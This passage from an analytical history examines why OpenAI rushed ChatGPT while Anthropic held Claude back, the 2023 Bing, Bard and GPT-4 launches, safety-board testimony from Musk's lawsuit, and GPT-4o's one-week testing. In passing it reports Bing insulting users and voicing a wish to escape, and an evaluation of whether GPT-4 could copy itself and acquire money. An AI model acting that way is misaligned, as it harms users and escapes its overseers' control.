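By the summer of 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each had an unreleased chatbot. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Anthropic kept Claude for research and released it in March 2023. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI until the end of 2020, and both companies said they were building AI for the good of humanity. Because the companies had so much in common, comparing their opposite decisions tests their motives better than studying either decision alone.

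| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Finishes training the GPT-3.5 models and starts building a chatbot | Trains the first version of Claude |
| Mid-2022 to autumn | Tries the chatbot on test users, then shelves it for specialised tools | Builds a Claude assistant for the office messaging program Slack, but does not launch it |
| Mid-November 2022 | Hears a rumour about Anthropic; Altman orders a quick launch | Has no launch coming up |
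| 30 November 2022 | Releases ChatGPT, free of charge | Keeps Claude for research |
| March 2023 | Releases GPT-4 | Releases Claude to customers |

### Why ChatGPT came out in November

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) gave one reason for releasing ChatGPT, which was to get users' feedback and learn the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses. It ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview" and made it free while the preview lasted. It described the release as the latest step in its iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successive models early so that the developer and society learn from each. OpenAI said that lessons from earlier models had helped it reduce harmful and false answers, but admitted that ChatGPT would still sometimes follow harmful instructions.

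In *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, explained why the company had set the chatbot aside for a time. A team had begun building it early in 2022 as a way to improve OpenAI's models, since people in conversation constantly show whether an answer was useful. But test users did not know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to make expert chatbots for particular professions and found it lacked the data to train them. Brockman described the public release as close to a desperate last attempt and admitted he had doubted it would work. In the Forbes interview that Willison quotes, he said, "None of us were that enamored by it."

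Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) identified Anthropic as the rival behind the fears that the New York Times had reported in February 2023. By Hao's account, OpenAI's leaders heard that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot, although Anthropic had no launch planned for the near future. In June 2026 Reuters published a fuller version, which Inside Retail carried. Four people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had considered launching an assistant with GPT-4, its next large model, in March 2023. When the rumour reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022, Altman told staff to produce a chatbot as quickly as possible. One of the four remembered the mood as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

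These accounts can be reconciled. Brockman explained why OpenAI had an unused chatbot ready, and Reuters explained why it came out in November instead of the following spring. The accounts differ mainly in their sources, with named executives describing feedback and failed experiments and anonymous sources citing competition from Anthropic. Even the Forbes account includes some competition, since it lists the excitement around Stable Diffusion and similar tools as one reason OpenAI changed its mind.

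The three publications that reported a fear of rivals may have interviewed some of the same people, so they can't be counted as three independent sources. By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were also racing to go public, which made a story about their rivalry timely. But the New York Times had reported both the two-week deadline and the fear of rivals within three months of the launch, when few people outside the industry had heard of Anthropic.

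On 1 October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT, Altman wrote to OpenAI's board about publishing a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it soon, before Stability AI or someone else did. Among the benefits he listed was that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came out as evidence in a lawsuit, and Willison reproduces it. It shows that Altman saw giving a model away as a way to weaken competitors, and that the timing mattered to him for that reason. It doesn't prove why he hurried ChatGPT, because it concerns a different release, which OpenAI did not go ahead with at the time.

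The case that OpenAI launched ChatGPT for money is weaker, because none of the people who described the decision, named or anonymous, mentioned investors. The company did need money. According to documents that Kahn saw, OpenAI expected revenue of just under $30 million in 2022 and costs about eighteen times as high. It was raising a large sum when ChatGPT came out, and said the timing was a coincidence. A sceptic could answer that the funding round was a good reason to launch in November, because the Microsoft deal was done by late January and a March launch would have come too late to help.

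OpenAI's low expectations for ChatGPT are also evidence against the idea that it released the chatbot to impress investors, though some people there expected more than others. Altman said he had expected about a tenth of the excitement that ChatGPT caused. A million people tried it in the first five days, so a tenth would still have been 100,000, a respectable audience for a demonstration. John Schulman, who led the work on the chat interface, expected it to gain a following, but nothing so large. After the launch, investment firms scrambled for OpenAI's shares, and the company forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024. Those later forecasts explain why OpenAI built a business on ChatGPT, but not why it launched it.

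Competitive pressure therefore seems to have fixed the date of a launch that OpenAI was already considering.

None of these accounts mentions a safety test that OpenAI dropped to meet the very short two-week deadline. The underlying model had finished training early in the year, test users had already tried the chatbot, and OpenAI's customers had been using InstructGPT, a closely related model, for months. If OpenAI skipped a safeguard in its hurry, it was more likely the judgement of its own directors.

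### What the directors knew

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI in 2022, and its duty was to the mission, ahead of any investor. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said on a podcast in May 2024 that OpenAI had announced ChatGPT without warning the board (Fortune, 2024). In a video deposition two years later, she testified that the board had found out through social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said.

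Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Both witnesses had reasons to be hard on Altman. Toner had voted to dismiss him in November 2023. Zilis works for Elon Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But they agreed on the main point, and Toner had made it publicly long before the trial.

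Altman thought the ChatGPT launch important enough to set aside the company's plans and give staff a two-week deadline. This weakens the best excuse for the silence, which is that ChatGPT looked unimportant. It used a model that was already months old, and boards do not usually approve every demonstration. Altman also knew how to consult the directors about a release, because he had written to them in October about the open model and promised to discuss it further at their next meeting. Had he written to them about ChatGPT in November, the outside directors could have asked how good the rumour was, and whether a rival's launch was any reason to bring forward their own.

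This testimony became public through Musk's 2024 lawsuit over OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure. He claimed that the company had abandoned its charitable purpose, and he asked the court to make it a nonprofit again and to order OpenAI and Microsoft to pay $150 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm. Musk owned a competing AI company, so he stood to gain if OpenAI lost. His side used the ChatGPT episode as evidence that OpenAI's managers hid important decisions from the board that was meant to supervise them. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported that Altman rejected the claim in his own testimony and repeated OpenAI's old argument that a nonprofit could not have raised enough money.

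The case ended on 18 May 2026 without a ruling on any of this. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had waited too long to sue, and that the judge agreed and dismissed the case. According to the Free Press Journal, the time limit was three years for the claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and two years for the claim that its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves. Musk had filed in August 2024, so the cutoffs were August 2021 and August 2022, and the jury must have concluded that he knew enough to sue before ChatGPT existed.

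Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when the time to sue ran out was a question of fact. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), she said there was so much evidence for the jury's answer that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". The directors' statements about ChatGPT remain sworn evidence, but the court never decided whether the launch broke any duty.

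### Why Anthropic waited

Anthropic explained its position in *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023. The company had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but had put safety research ahead of a public launch. It believed that it needed the most capable models to study their dangers, but that building them might push others to deploy dangerous technology sooner. So it generally didn't publish its work on making models more capable and was careful about demonstrating what they could do. By then it had begun to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

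Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave more detail in 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. When his interviewer said a cynic would call the company's talk of mission marketing, he offered the delay as a counterexample. He said Anthropic had held Claude back for "roughly six months" because the technology was so new that the company was unsure whether the model was safe and whether it wanted to "kick off a race". Anthropic had arguably had the chance to take ChatGPT's place. Amodei thought that waiting had "real commercial consequences", which he did not quantify, and that it had set the company's culture.

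Anthropic's post of March 2023 says it released Claude because the gap with public models had narrowed, and cites no finding about Claude's safety. The gap had narrowed mainly because OpenAI had released a better model. This suggests that Anthropic had held Claude back mainly because it was reluctant to start a race, a reason that should lapse once another company starts one. Doubts about safety should have lasted until testing settled them. If that is right, OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because of Claude, and ChatGPT then removed Anthropic's main reason for keeping Claude back.

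Amodei also told the Council that nobody truly knows what a model can do "until they're deployed to a million people". If he was right, six more months of laboratory research at Anthropic would have left many of the safety doubts unresolved.

A reader commenting on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, the LessWrong copy of the post, noticed that Claude's lead over public models had shrunk but not disappeared, so Claude seemed to be ahead of anything the public could use when Anthropic released it. The reader had recently heard from an employee that Anthropic meant to stay near the front of the field, so that its research would be relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. Releasing Claude while it was still ahead fits that policy poorly. The reader was also frightened that the two companies most associated with safety were speeding up AI by competing with each other.

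Even a company that followed the policy perfectly would have limited influence on the pace of releases. It would join any race that another developer started, though it would never start one itself, so the least cautious developer would decide when models came out.

### Whether Anthropic had a product to hold back

A sceptic would say that Anthropic presented an ordinary lack of readiness as a matter of principle. Tom Brown, one of its founders, provided some evidence for this in an August 2025 interview, when he said of the early days that "we didn't know if we were necessarily going to make a product", according to the transcript at InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*. Summify's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), a machine-written summary of the same interview, dates the Slack assistant to the middle of 2022. It attributes the decision not to launch to uncertainty about the effect on society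 and the poor state of the systems Anthropic would have needed to serve many users.

The second reason matters because a company that cannot serve the public gives up little by declining to. Anthropic was still young in 2022 and had started with seven founders and far less money than OpenAI. If it had opened Claude to everyone that September, the service might well have been overloaded. A launch to a few businesses would have been much easier, but Anthropic didn't attempt that either.

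The chief executive's figure of six months also leaves part of the year unexplained, because it dates the delay from September 2022 and Anthropic had trained Claude that spring. Either he was counting from when Claude could have become a product, after a summer of ordinary preparation, or the delay was longer than he remembered. In the first case, both motives could apply, since Anthropic would not have been ready to release Claude until the autumn and would then have chosen to wait.

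Anthropic also did not know what it was giving up when it held Claude back. OpenAI's own staff thought a chatbot was unexciting until the public proved them wrong, and Anthropic had no reason to know better. Giving up a product of uncertain value is easier than giving up a known success like ChatGPT, and Amodei's phrase about the chance to "seize the ChatGPT moment" makes it sound as if Anthropic understood the sacrifice better than it could have at the time.

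On the other side, the Slack assistant suggests that Claude was more than a research model, and Anthropic published its explanation in March 2023, two years before anyone put the cynic's question to Amodei. In every account, worry about the consequences played a part, but all the accounts come from Anthropic's people and date from after ChatGPT's success. A lawsuit made Altman's emails public and put OpenAI's former directors under oath, but Anthropic has faced nothing similar over its choices in 2022. Most likely, caution was a real reason for holding Claude back, but Anthropic gave up less by waiting than it now suggests. An internal message from the summer of 2022 showing that Anthropic considered a launch and decided against it would settle the matter.

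### What the delay changed

If Anthropic had released Claude in September 2022, the public race might have started two or three months earlier than it did, with Anthropic in front. If Anthropic had still waited but no rumour had reached OpenAI, and OpenAI had kept to the idea of launching with GPT-4 in March 2023, the race would have started three or four months later. So Anthropic's restraint delayed the race by about as much as OpenAI's alarm brought it forward.

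These estimates are rough. If Anthropic, then little known, had launched Claude in September with few servers and perhaps only business customers, the launch might have attracted no attention. ChatGPT was free, simple and open to anyone, which may have mattered more than when it launched. OpenAI could also have changed its plans again before the spring.

Still, the race was probably not far off. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reported at the launch that DeepMind, which Google owned, had recently built a chatbot called Sparrow but decided against releasing it on safety grounds. Google was meanwhile letting people try its own language model, LaMDA, in a test environment. At least four leading developers therefore had something like ChatGPT, and three of them were holding back or moving slowly. That could not last long, because any of the four could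 end it by releasing a chatbot, and OpenAI was already preparing to. A few months is also short compared with the years that safety researchers would have liked, though it is longer than the testing period for many later models.

Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back changed who led the race more clearly than it changed when the race began. Google and Microsoft rushed out their own chatbots in early 2023 in response to OpenAI. Reuters says Anthropic needed about three years to catch up with OpenAI. By November 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million monthly users. Anthropic's 2023 revenue was about a fifth of what OpenAI had forecast for itself. Much of that gap would have existed anyway, because OpenAI had the Microsoft deal and a paid API since 2020, so the gap doesn't measure what Anthropic lost by waiting.

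Whatever Anthropic lost by the delay, the loss did not prove permanent. The company concentrated on business customers, and after it released a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code, in late 2025, OpenAI moved resources into a competing product. The delay may even have helped Anthropic recruit. Brown credits its ability to grow without office politics largely to its first hundred employees, who all came for the mission when they could have earned more elsewhere, and a company that had visibly passed up a launch would find such people easier to attract. Nobody in 2022 could have planned for that benefit, so the delay was not a commercial trick, but Anthropic's sacrifice and its long-term interest were less opposed than they seemed.

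### A director's praise for a rival

In October 2023, Toner and her co-authors published a paper through Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that held up the delay as an example of how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say. The paper recommends costly signals, which are statements or actions that will harm the sender if it fails to keep its word. One kind is an installment cost, a loss that the sender will bear in the future. They put Anthropic's delay in this category because the company accepted that holding Claude back might reduce its later revenue. They thought Anthropic was trying to encourage responsible habits in the industry, and they contrasted its patience with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have set off.

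One gap in the analysis is that a signal needs somebody to receive it. In 2022 Anthropic kept quiet about Claude, and the only news that reached OpenAI was a false rumour of a launch. If Anthropic had announced that it had a chatbot and would not release it until others did, Altman might have felt no need to hurry. He might equally have hurried more, knowing for certain that a rival had one ready. By the time Anthropic explained the delay, the race it hoped to avoid had begun. Governments and customers could still learn something about the company's character from the delay, but its later conduct is also relevant. In 2026 Anthropic amended a core safety principle as competition grew. In *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, a critic at the AI Now Institute described the change as dropping a "veneer of safety".

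The paper caused trouble because Toner sat on OpenAI's board. Altman reprimanded her in an email, which Futurism quotes from the New York Times. He wrote that they were not "on the same page on the damage of all this" and that any criticism from a director "carries a lot of weight". The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection regulator, was investigating OpenAI at the time, and Altman said the paper put the company at risk. In the quoted passages, he complains about the harm to OpenAI but does not dispute what the paper said about ChatGPT.

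According to Fortune (2024), Toner later claimed that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. The writer Gwern, quoted by Willison, argued that removing her would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by choosing the next directors. The board dismissed him in November 2023. Reuters reported that while looking for alternatives, directors spoke briefly with Amodei about merging OpenAI and Anthropic under his leadership. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board.

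Bret Taylor, by then OpenAI's chair, replied for the company in 2024. According to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*, Taylor said the company was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the subject, and OpenAI said a review had found that the board dismissed Altman for reasons other than the ones she gave. This reply addresses her account of the dismissal but not her statement that the directors had no warning of ChatGPT, which she repeated under oath two years later.

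## GPT-4, Bing and Bard: the race to deploy in early 2023

Within four months of ChatGPT's launch, Microsoft had added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, Google had released one called Bard, and OpenAI had released GPT-4, a larger model it had been preparing since before ChatGPT existed. The dates support the frequent description of these launches as a chain reaction for Google, but less well for Microsoft, which was testing a chatbot in India before ChatGPT came out, and hardly at all for OpenAI, which released GPT-4 in about the month it had planned.

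| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early August 2022 | OpenAI starts preparing GPT-4 for release |
| 23 November 2022 | A user in India complains to Microsoft about a Bing chatbot |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Google's managers declare a "code red" |
| 23 January 2023 | Microsoft announces its new investment in OpenAI |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard, for a small group of testers |
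| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft opens the new Bing to a limited set of users |
| 17 February 2023 | Microsoft limits the length of Bing conversations |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic releases Claude |
| 21 March 2023 | Google begins opening Bard to the public |

### What fixed the dates

Google had held back the longest. It had shown its conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not turned it into a product. After the "code red" over ChatGPT, it took less than two months to announce Bard. The announcement came the day before Microsoft presented the new Bing, and the public could not use Bard for another six weeks. Google probably announced the unfinished product when it did in response to Microsoft.

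In its rush to release Bard, Google published an advertisement that showed the chatbot giving a wrong answer about which telescope had first photographed a planet outside the solar system. When journalists pointed this out, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. Investors wanted Google to answer ChatGPT, but they also punished it for looking unready, so their pressure did not only favour speed.

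Microsoft was openly competitive with Google. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge on launch day that he wanted people to know Microsoft had "made them dance". But the project was older than ChatGPT. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. ChatGPT may still have affected how soon Microsoft offered the feature elsewhere.

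OpenAI's release date moved least. According to Reuters' sources, the company had been considering March 2023 for an assistant built on GPT-4 before it heard the rumour about Anthropic, and it released GPT-4 on 14 March. Neither ChatGPT's success nor Google's announcement seems to have brought the release forward.

### Warnings before the launches

Google staff had warned against releasing Bard. Bloomberg reported in April 2023, from internal messages and interviews with current and former employees, that one tester had called it "a pathological liar" and another had asked the company not to launch it. Staff complained that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash and that its advice on scuba diving could kill. Harsh comments are normal when a company asks employees to find faults, so the more serious report was that Jen Gennai, who led the team that reviewed Google's AI for ethical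 problems, had overruled reviewers who thought Bard could cause harm and was not ready. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited, experimental launch. On either account, Google knew of the objections when it launched Bard.

Microsoft received a warning on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's launch, when a user in India wrote on its support forum about a misbehaving Bing chatbot. Fortune (2023) reported that the user had received the message "you are irrelevant and doomed". According to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, the complaints from India concerned long conversations. In February 2023 the same thing happened in public. Bing insulted users, and in a long exchange with New York Times journalist Kevin Roose, it produced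 declarations of love and a wish to escape from the search engine.

OpenAI, too, had warned Microsoft against putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing too early, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Wall Street Journal report, which Lokmat Times carried in an agency version. They said OpenAI had cautioned that reducing the model's wrong and strange answers would take time. They also said most teams at Microsoft could not see the model's code or weights. The engineers who built the Bing chatbot may therefore have depended heavily on OpenAI's judgement of the model, which makes it harder to excuse Microsoft for ignoring the advice.

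On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation with Bing to five questions and each user to fifty a day, because long exchanges seemed to confuse the model. It loosened the limits within days, but took months to make longer conversations reliable.

Microsoft tried the chatbot on a limited group, found a fault and dealt with it in ten days, which a defender of early release could say was the method working as intended. But a customer had described the fault on Microsoft's own forum eleven weeks before the launch, though it is unclear whether anyone responsible for the launch had read the complaint. The remedy, a limit on conversations, needed no research, and Microsoft could easily have applied it from the first day.

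### GPT-4's six months

OpenAI tested GPT-4 much more thoroughly. According to the system card, the part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that covers the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. Outside experts tried to draw harmful answers from early versions, and OpenAI used their findings to train the model to refuse such requests.

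According to OpenAI, after this work GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to answer requests for forbidden content. It also followed OpenAI's rules 29% more often when responding to sensitive questions, such as those about medicine or self-harm. But when a tester asked the finished model for a program that rated people's attractiveness by race and gender, it still offered a simple script, with a note that the topic was subjective and potentially controversial.

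At least one safety test of GPT-4 was unfinished at launch. OpenAI had given early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to find out whether the model could copy itself to new computers and acquire money without help. The early versions could not, but the center did not have the final version, which OpenAI said had improved in some of the areas that had limited the earlier ones. OpenAI wrote that the center would have to test the final model, and train it further for the task, before anyone could make "a reliable judgement". It released the model before this was done. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, and the early results gave little cause for alarm, but a company that put completing its tests first would have waited.

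On the day OpenAI launched GPT-4, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, confirmed that the new Bing had been running on a version of the model. People outside both companies had therefore been using GPT-4 for five weeks of the six months that OpenAI spent preparing to release it in its own products.

### What the forecasters predicted

OpenAI said another reason for the six months was its fear of starting a race. It defined "acceleration risk" as the danger that competition would lower safety standards, spread bad habits and bring powerful AI sooner. To measure this risk, it recruited forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to GPT-4's timing, publicity and method of sale would affect concrete signs of acceleration.

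The forecasters predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months, or publicising it more quietly than GPT-3, would reduce acceleration. OpenAI did not publish the number of forecasters or the size of the predicted effects, so readers cannot tell how much the extra delay would have slowed the race.

OpenAI didn't wait another six months or keep the launch especially quiet. It demonstrated GPT-4 live online and named companies that were already using it. In written testimony that OpenAI published two months later, Altman told the US Senate that GPT-4's users included Morgan Stanley, Stripe and Khan Academy. The system card mentions conversations with "launch partners", so OpenAI had been lining up customers while it ran its safety tests.

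OpenAI replied that keeping a launch quiet has limited effect when people can easily try the new ability. It said it had learned this from recent releases, and ChatGPT, which it had launched as a modest research preview, fits that description. This is a good reason to doubt the forecasters' prediction about publicity. If anything, it strengthens their prediction about delay, because a company that cannot release a model quietly can change only the release date.

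Other arguments against the extra delay are stronger. The forecasters were asked about one risk, but OpenAI also had to weigh the benefits of GPT-4 and what it would learn from users. Holding back OpenAI's own version in March would have slowed rivals less than it would have in November, because ChatGPT had already set off the race and Bing was running on GPT-4. OpenAI could have made these arguments in the system card, but it wrote only that the launch balanced reducing risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment.

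OpenAI also studied GPT-4's likely effect abroad and concluded that it would mainly increase demand for competing products there. Google's reaction to ChatGPT had just shown how this works. A popular product proves that a market exists, so other developers can raise money more easily and feel more pressure to release their own products.

The report on GPT-4 also omits the model's size and training method, and OpenAI cited both safety and "the competitive landscape" as reasons. Companies rarely name competition as a motive in a document they publish on launch day. The secrecy served both purposes because it would slow copying and protect OpenAI's lead.

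### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft described a joint Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board, with processes dating from 2021, that reviewed sufficiently capable models for safety before their first release or their use in other products. The board reviewed GPT-4, among other models. Reporters often call it OpenAI's internal safety board, as *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) does, but Microsoft shared it. Microsoft therefore helped decide whether models it was waiting to use were ready.

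Much of what is known about the board's treatment comes from the May 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. Accounts of the trial often confuse three separate incidents.

One is Microsoft's test in India, where Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into Bing before the safety board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model presented a huge risk, but she objected that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Microsoft's earlier statement to Semafor mentioned only older models. The two accounts are compatible, because a test that began with those models in 2020 could have moved to GPT-4 by late 2022. The user who complained in November may have been talking to an older model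 or to GPT-4.

OpenAI's directors, who were supposed to oversee the company, apparently heard about the India test by accident. According to Windows Central's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, an independent director learned of it from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it.

According to a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and Helen Toner later found that it had approved only one. Hagey's account relies on insiders, not sworn evidence. It is consistent with Toner's remark on a 2024 podcast, reported by Silicon UK, that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions". Toner may well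 have been one of Hagey's sources, so the two statements may not be independent.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman had falsely told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer, found that his account differed from Altman's, and made sure the model went through the board.

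Peters does not name the model, but Tasha McCauley, a former director, told a similar story about GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version that OpenAI released in November 2023. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report, says her claim was about GPT-4 Turbo's "launch in India", which seems to confuse it with Microsoft's test a year earlier. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, claimed Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. If Murati was talking about the same model, that is wrong, because she said it was reviewed. Molo made the claim while asking a paid expert witness to assume various facts, so it was not evidence.

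Altman's reported answers were general. When asked on cross-examination whether he was completely trustworthy, he said "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Two of the witnesses against him had their own interests, since Murati now runs a rival company and McCauley had voted to dismiss him. But Campbell had signed the 2023 letter asking for his return, and she conceded under cross-examination that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's own AI company.

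If these accounts are right, the safety board failed in India, and in the case of the unnamed model it worked only because Murati checked what she had been told. Neither incident shows a dangerous model reaching the public. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side paid to testify about nonprofits, argued that a board of directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Campbell's point about precedent is a stronger version of this argument. A company that skips a review when the stakes are small and it has little to lose by holding one gives no reason to think it would hold one when a launch worth billions depended on the result. Toner testified that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), so even the models it reviewed in 2022 may not have been reviewed rigorously.

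### Money to win and money to lose

Microsoft hoped to gain from search and had little to lose. On the day it launched the new Bing, it told investors that each percentage point of the search-advertising market was worth about $2 billion in revenue. It also expected a large return from OpenAI. GeekWire reported that Musk's lawyer questioned Nadella about a January 2023 memo in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion, about seven times the total investment of $13 billion. Because Smith made this projection before the Bing launch, the memo is better evidence of a profit motive than anything that has come out about ChatGPT, though it concerns the stake in OpenAI rather than Bing. Fortune (2023) reported that by October 2023 the Bing chatbot had won Microsoft very little of Google's market.

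Google already dominated search, and search advertising brought it about $162 billion in 2022. A chatbot that answers a question outright leaves less room for advertisements and costs more to run. A company that dominates a market gains less from a new product than a newcomer would, because part of what the product earns replaces the company's own sales. Economists call this the replacement effect. Nadella made the same point to the Financial Times in February 2023, saying that profit from search was extra for Microsoft, while Google had to defend all of it.

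Suppose a good chatbot would take $10 billion a year from Google's search income. While nobody else has one, Google loses that sum by releasing its own and nothing by waiting. Once a rival releases a chatbot that will take $8 billion anyway, releasing costs Google only $2 billion more than waiting, and Google keeps the users. Google now has a reason to hurry, even though its model and its worries about safety have not changed.

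Google could have turned LaMDA into a product in 2021 or 2022 but did so only after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that it was driven by fear for its existing business rather than hope of new sales. The timing also makes Google's earlier restraint harder to admire, because holding back was both the cautious and the profitable choice until a rival released a competing product. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, blamed "the push to retain dominance" for what she called a race to the bottom.

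OpenAI had no established business to protect, and its expected sales were too small to explain why it refused to delay GPT-4 further. It had forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023. Even if six more months of delay had cost it half of that, the loss would have been 1% of the $10 billion that Microsoft had just agreed to invest. But the deal did give OpenAI a reason to start earning money. Fortune (2023), which had seen documents describing the terms, reported that OpenAI would in effect hand over control to Microsoft until it had repaid more than the investment.

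OpenAI's position among its competitors was probably worth more to it than that year's sales. Anthropic released Claude on the same day as GPT-4, and Google opened Bard a week later. If OpenAI had followed the forecasters' advice to delay GPT-4, it would have spent the summer of 2023 competing against both with an older model, while Microsoft kept offering GPT-4 in Bing.

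## GPT-4o and its successors: launch dates, testing time and user approval, 2024–2025

OpenAI spent six months preparing GPT-4 for its March 2023 release. In May 2024, it gave its staff one week to test GPT-4o, the next model to power ChatGPT, for catastrophic risks. By then, ChatGPT had become OpenAI's core product, and rivals were trying to win over its paying subscribers.

A consumer business can influence when a company launches a model, and testing then has to fit into the time left. It can also influence what the company counts as a good model, because a developer with hundreds of millions of users can measure what they like much more easily than what is good for them. Neither effect has to lower the safety standard. A company that launches in May to upstage a competitor may still run every test it would have run before a September launch and require the same results. It lowers the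 standard if it drops a test, shortens one so much that it can find very little, or accepts a result it would otherwise have rejected.

### One week in the spring of 2024

In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously, and it set up a preparedness team to look for catastrophic risks, which it defined as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. GPT-4o was the first big chance to use the team's procedure. In July 2024 three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it. Testers fitted the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

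OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" but admitted that the launch had been stressful. An anonymous representative of the preparedness team said a week was enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed", and that this was "just not the best way to do it". The team had held rehearsals in the weeks before and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April the representative had also agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

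The fallback plan makes the party look less reckless, since OpenAI expected to have a tested model to launch on the day. It also shows how firmly the leaders had fixed the date, because a bad result would have changed which version came out but not when. The plan was sensible as long as somebody could recognise a bad result in time, but the preparedness team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reads the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have little time to study them.

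Some testing took place outside that week. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages between them, tried successive versions of the model from early March 2024 until late June, about six weeks after the launch. That partly fits Held's statement that OpenAI initially withheld some multimedia features to continue its safety work, but it also means some of the testing came too late to affect the decision to launch.

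Nobody reported that the one-week tests found anything alarming, and even the staff who complained had expected the model to pass, so there is no sign that OpenAI lowered the pass mark. By its own representative's account, OpenAI did reduce the scrutiny, and it promised to allow more time in future. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of rushed safety work, but he had left in February, so he was talking about earlier products.

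The Post's sources did not explain why OpenAI's leaders chose May. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's developer conference. Companies often try to upstage one another, and the timing suggests that OpenAI may have been doing so. The explicit claim that OpenAI chose the date because of Google comes from people who are suing OpenAI.

### What the lawsuits allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT running GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August, blaming his death partly on the hurried launch (*Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*). OpenAI has confirmed some of the facts in their account, but other claims have not yet been proved.

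| Claim in the complaint | Other evidence for it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI did the safety evaluation in one week | OpenAI confirmed this for the catastrophic-risk tests. Outside testers had begun in March |
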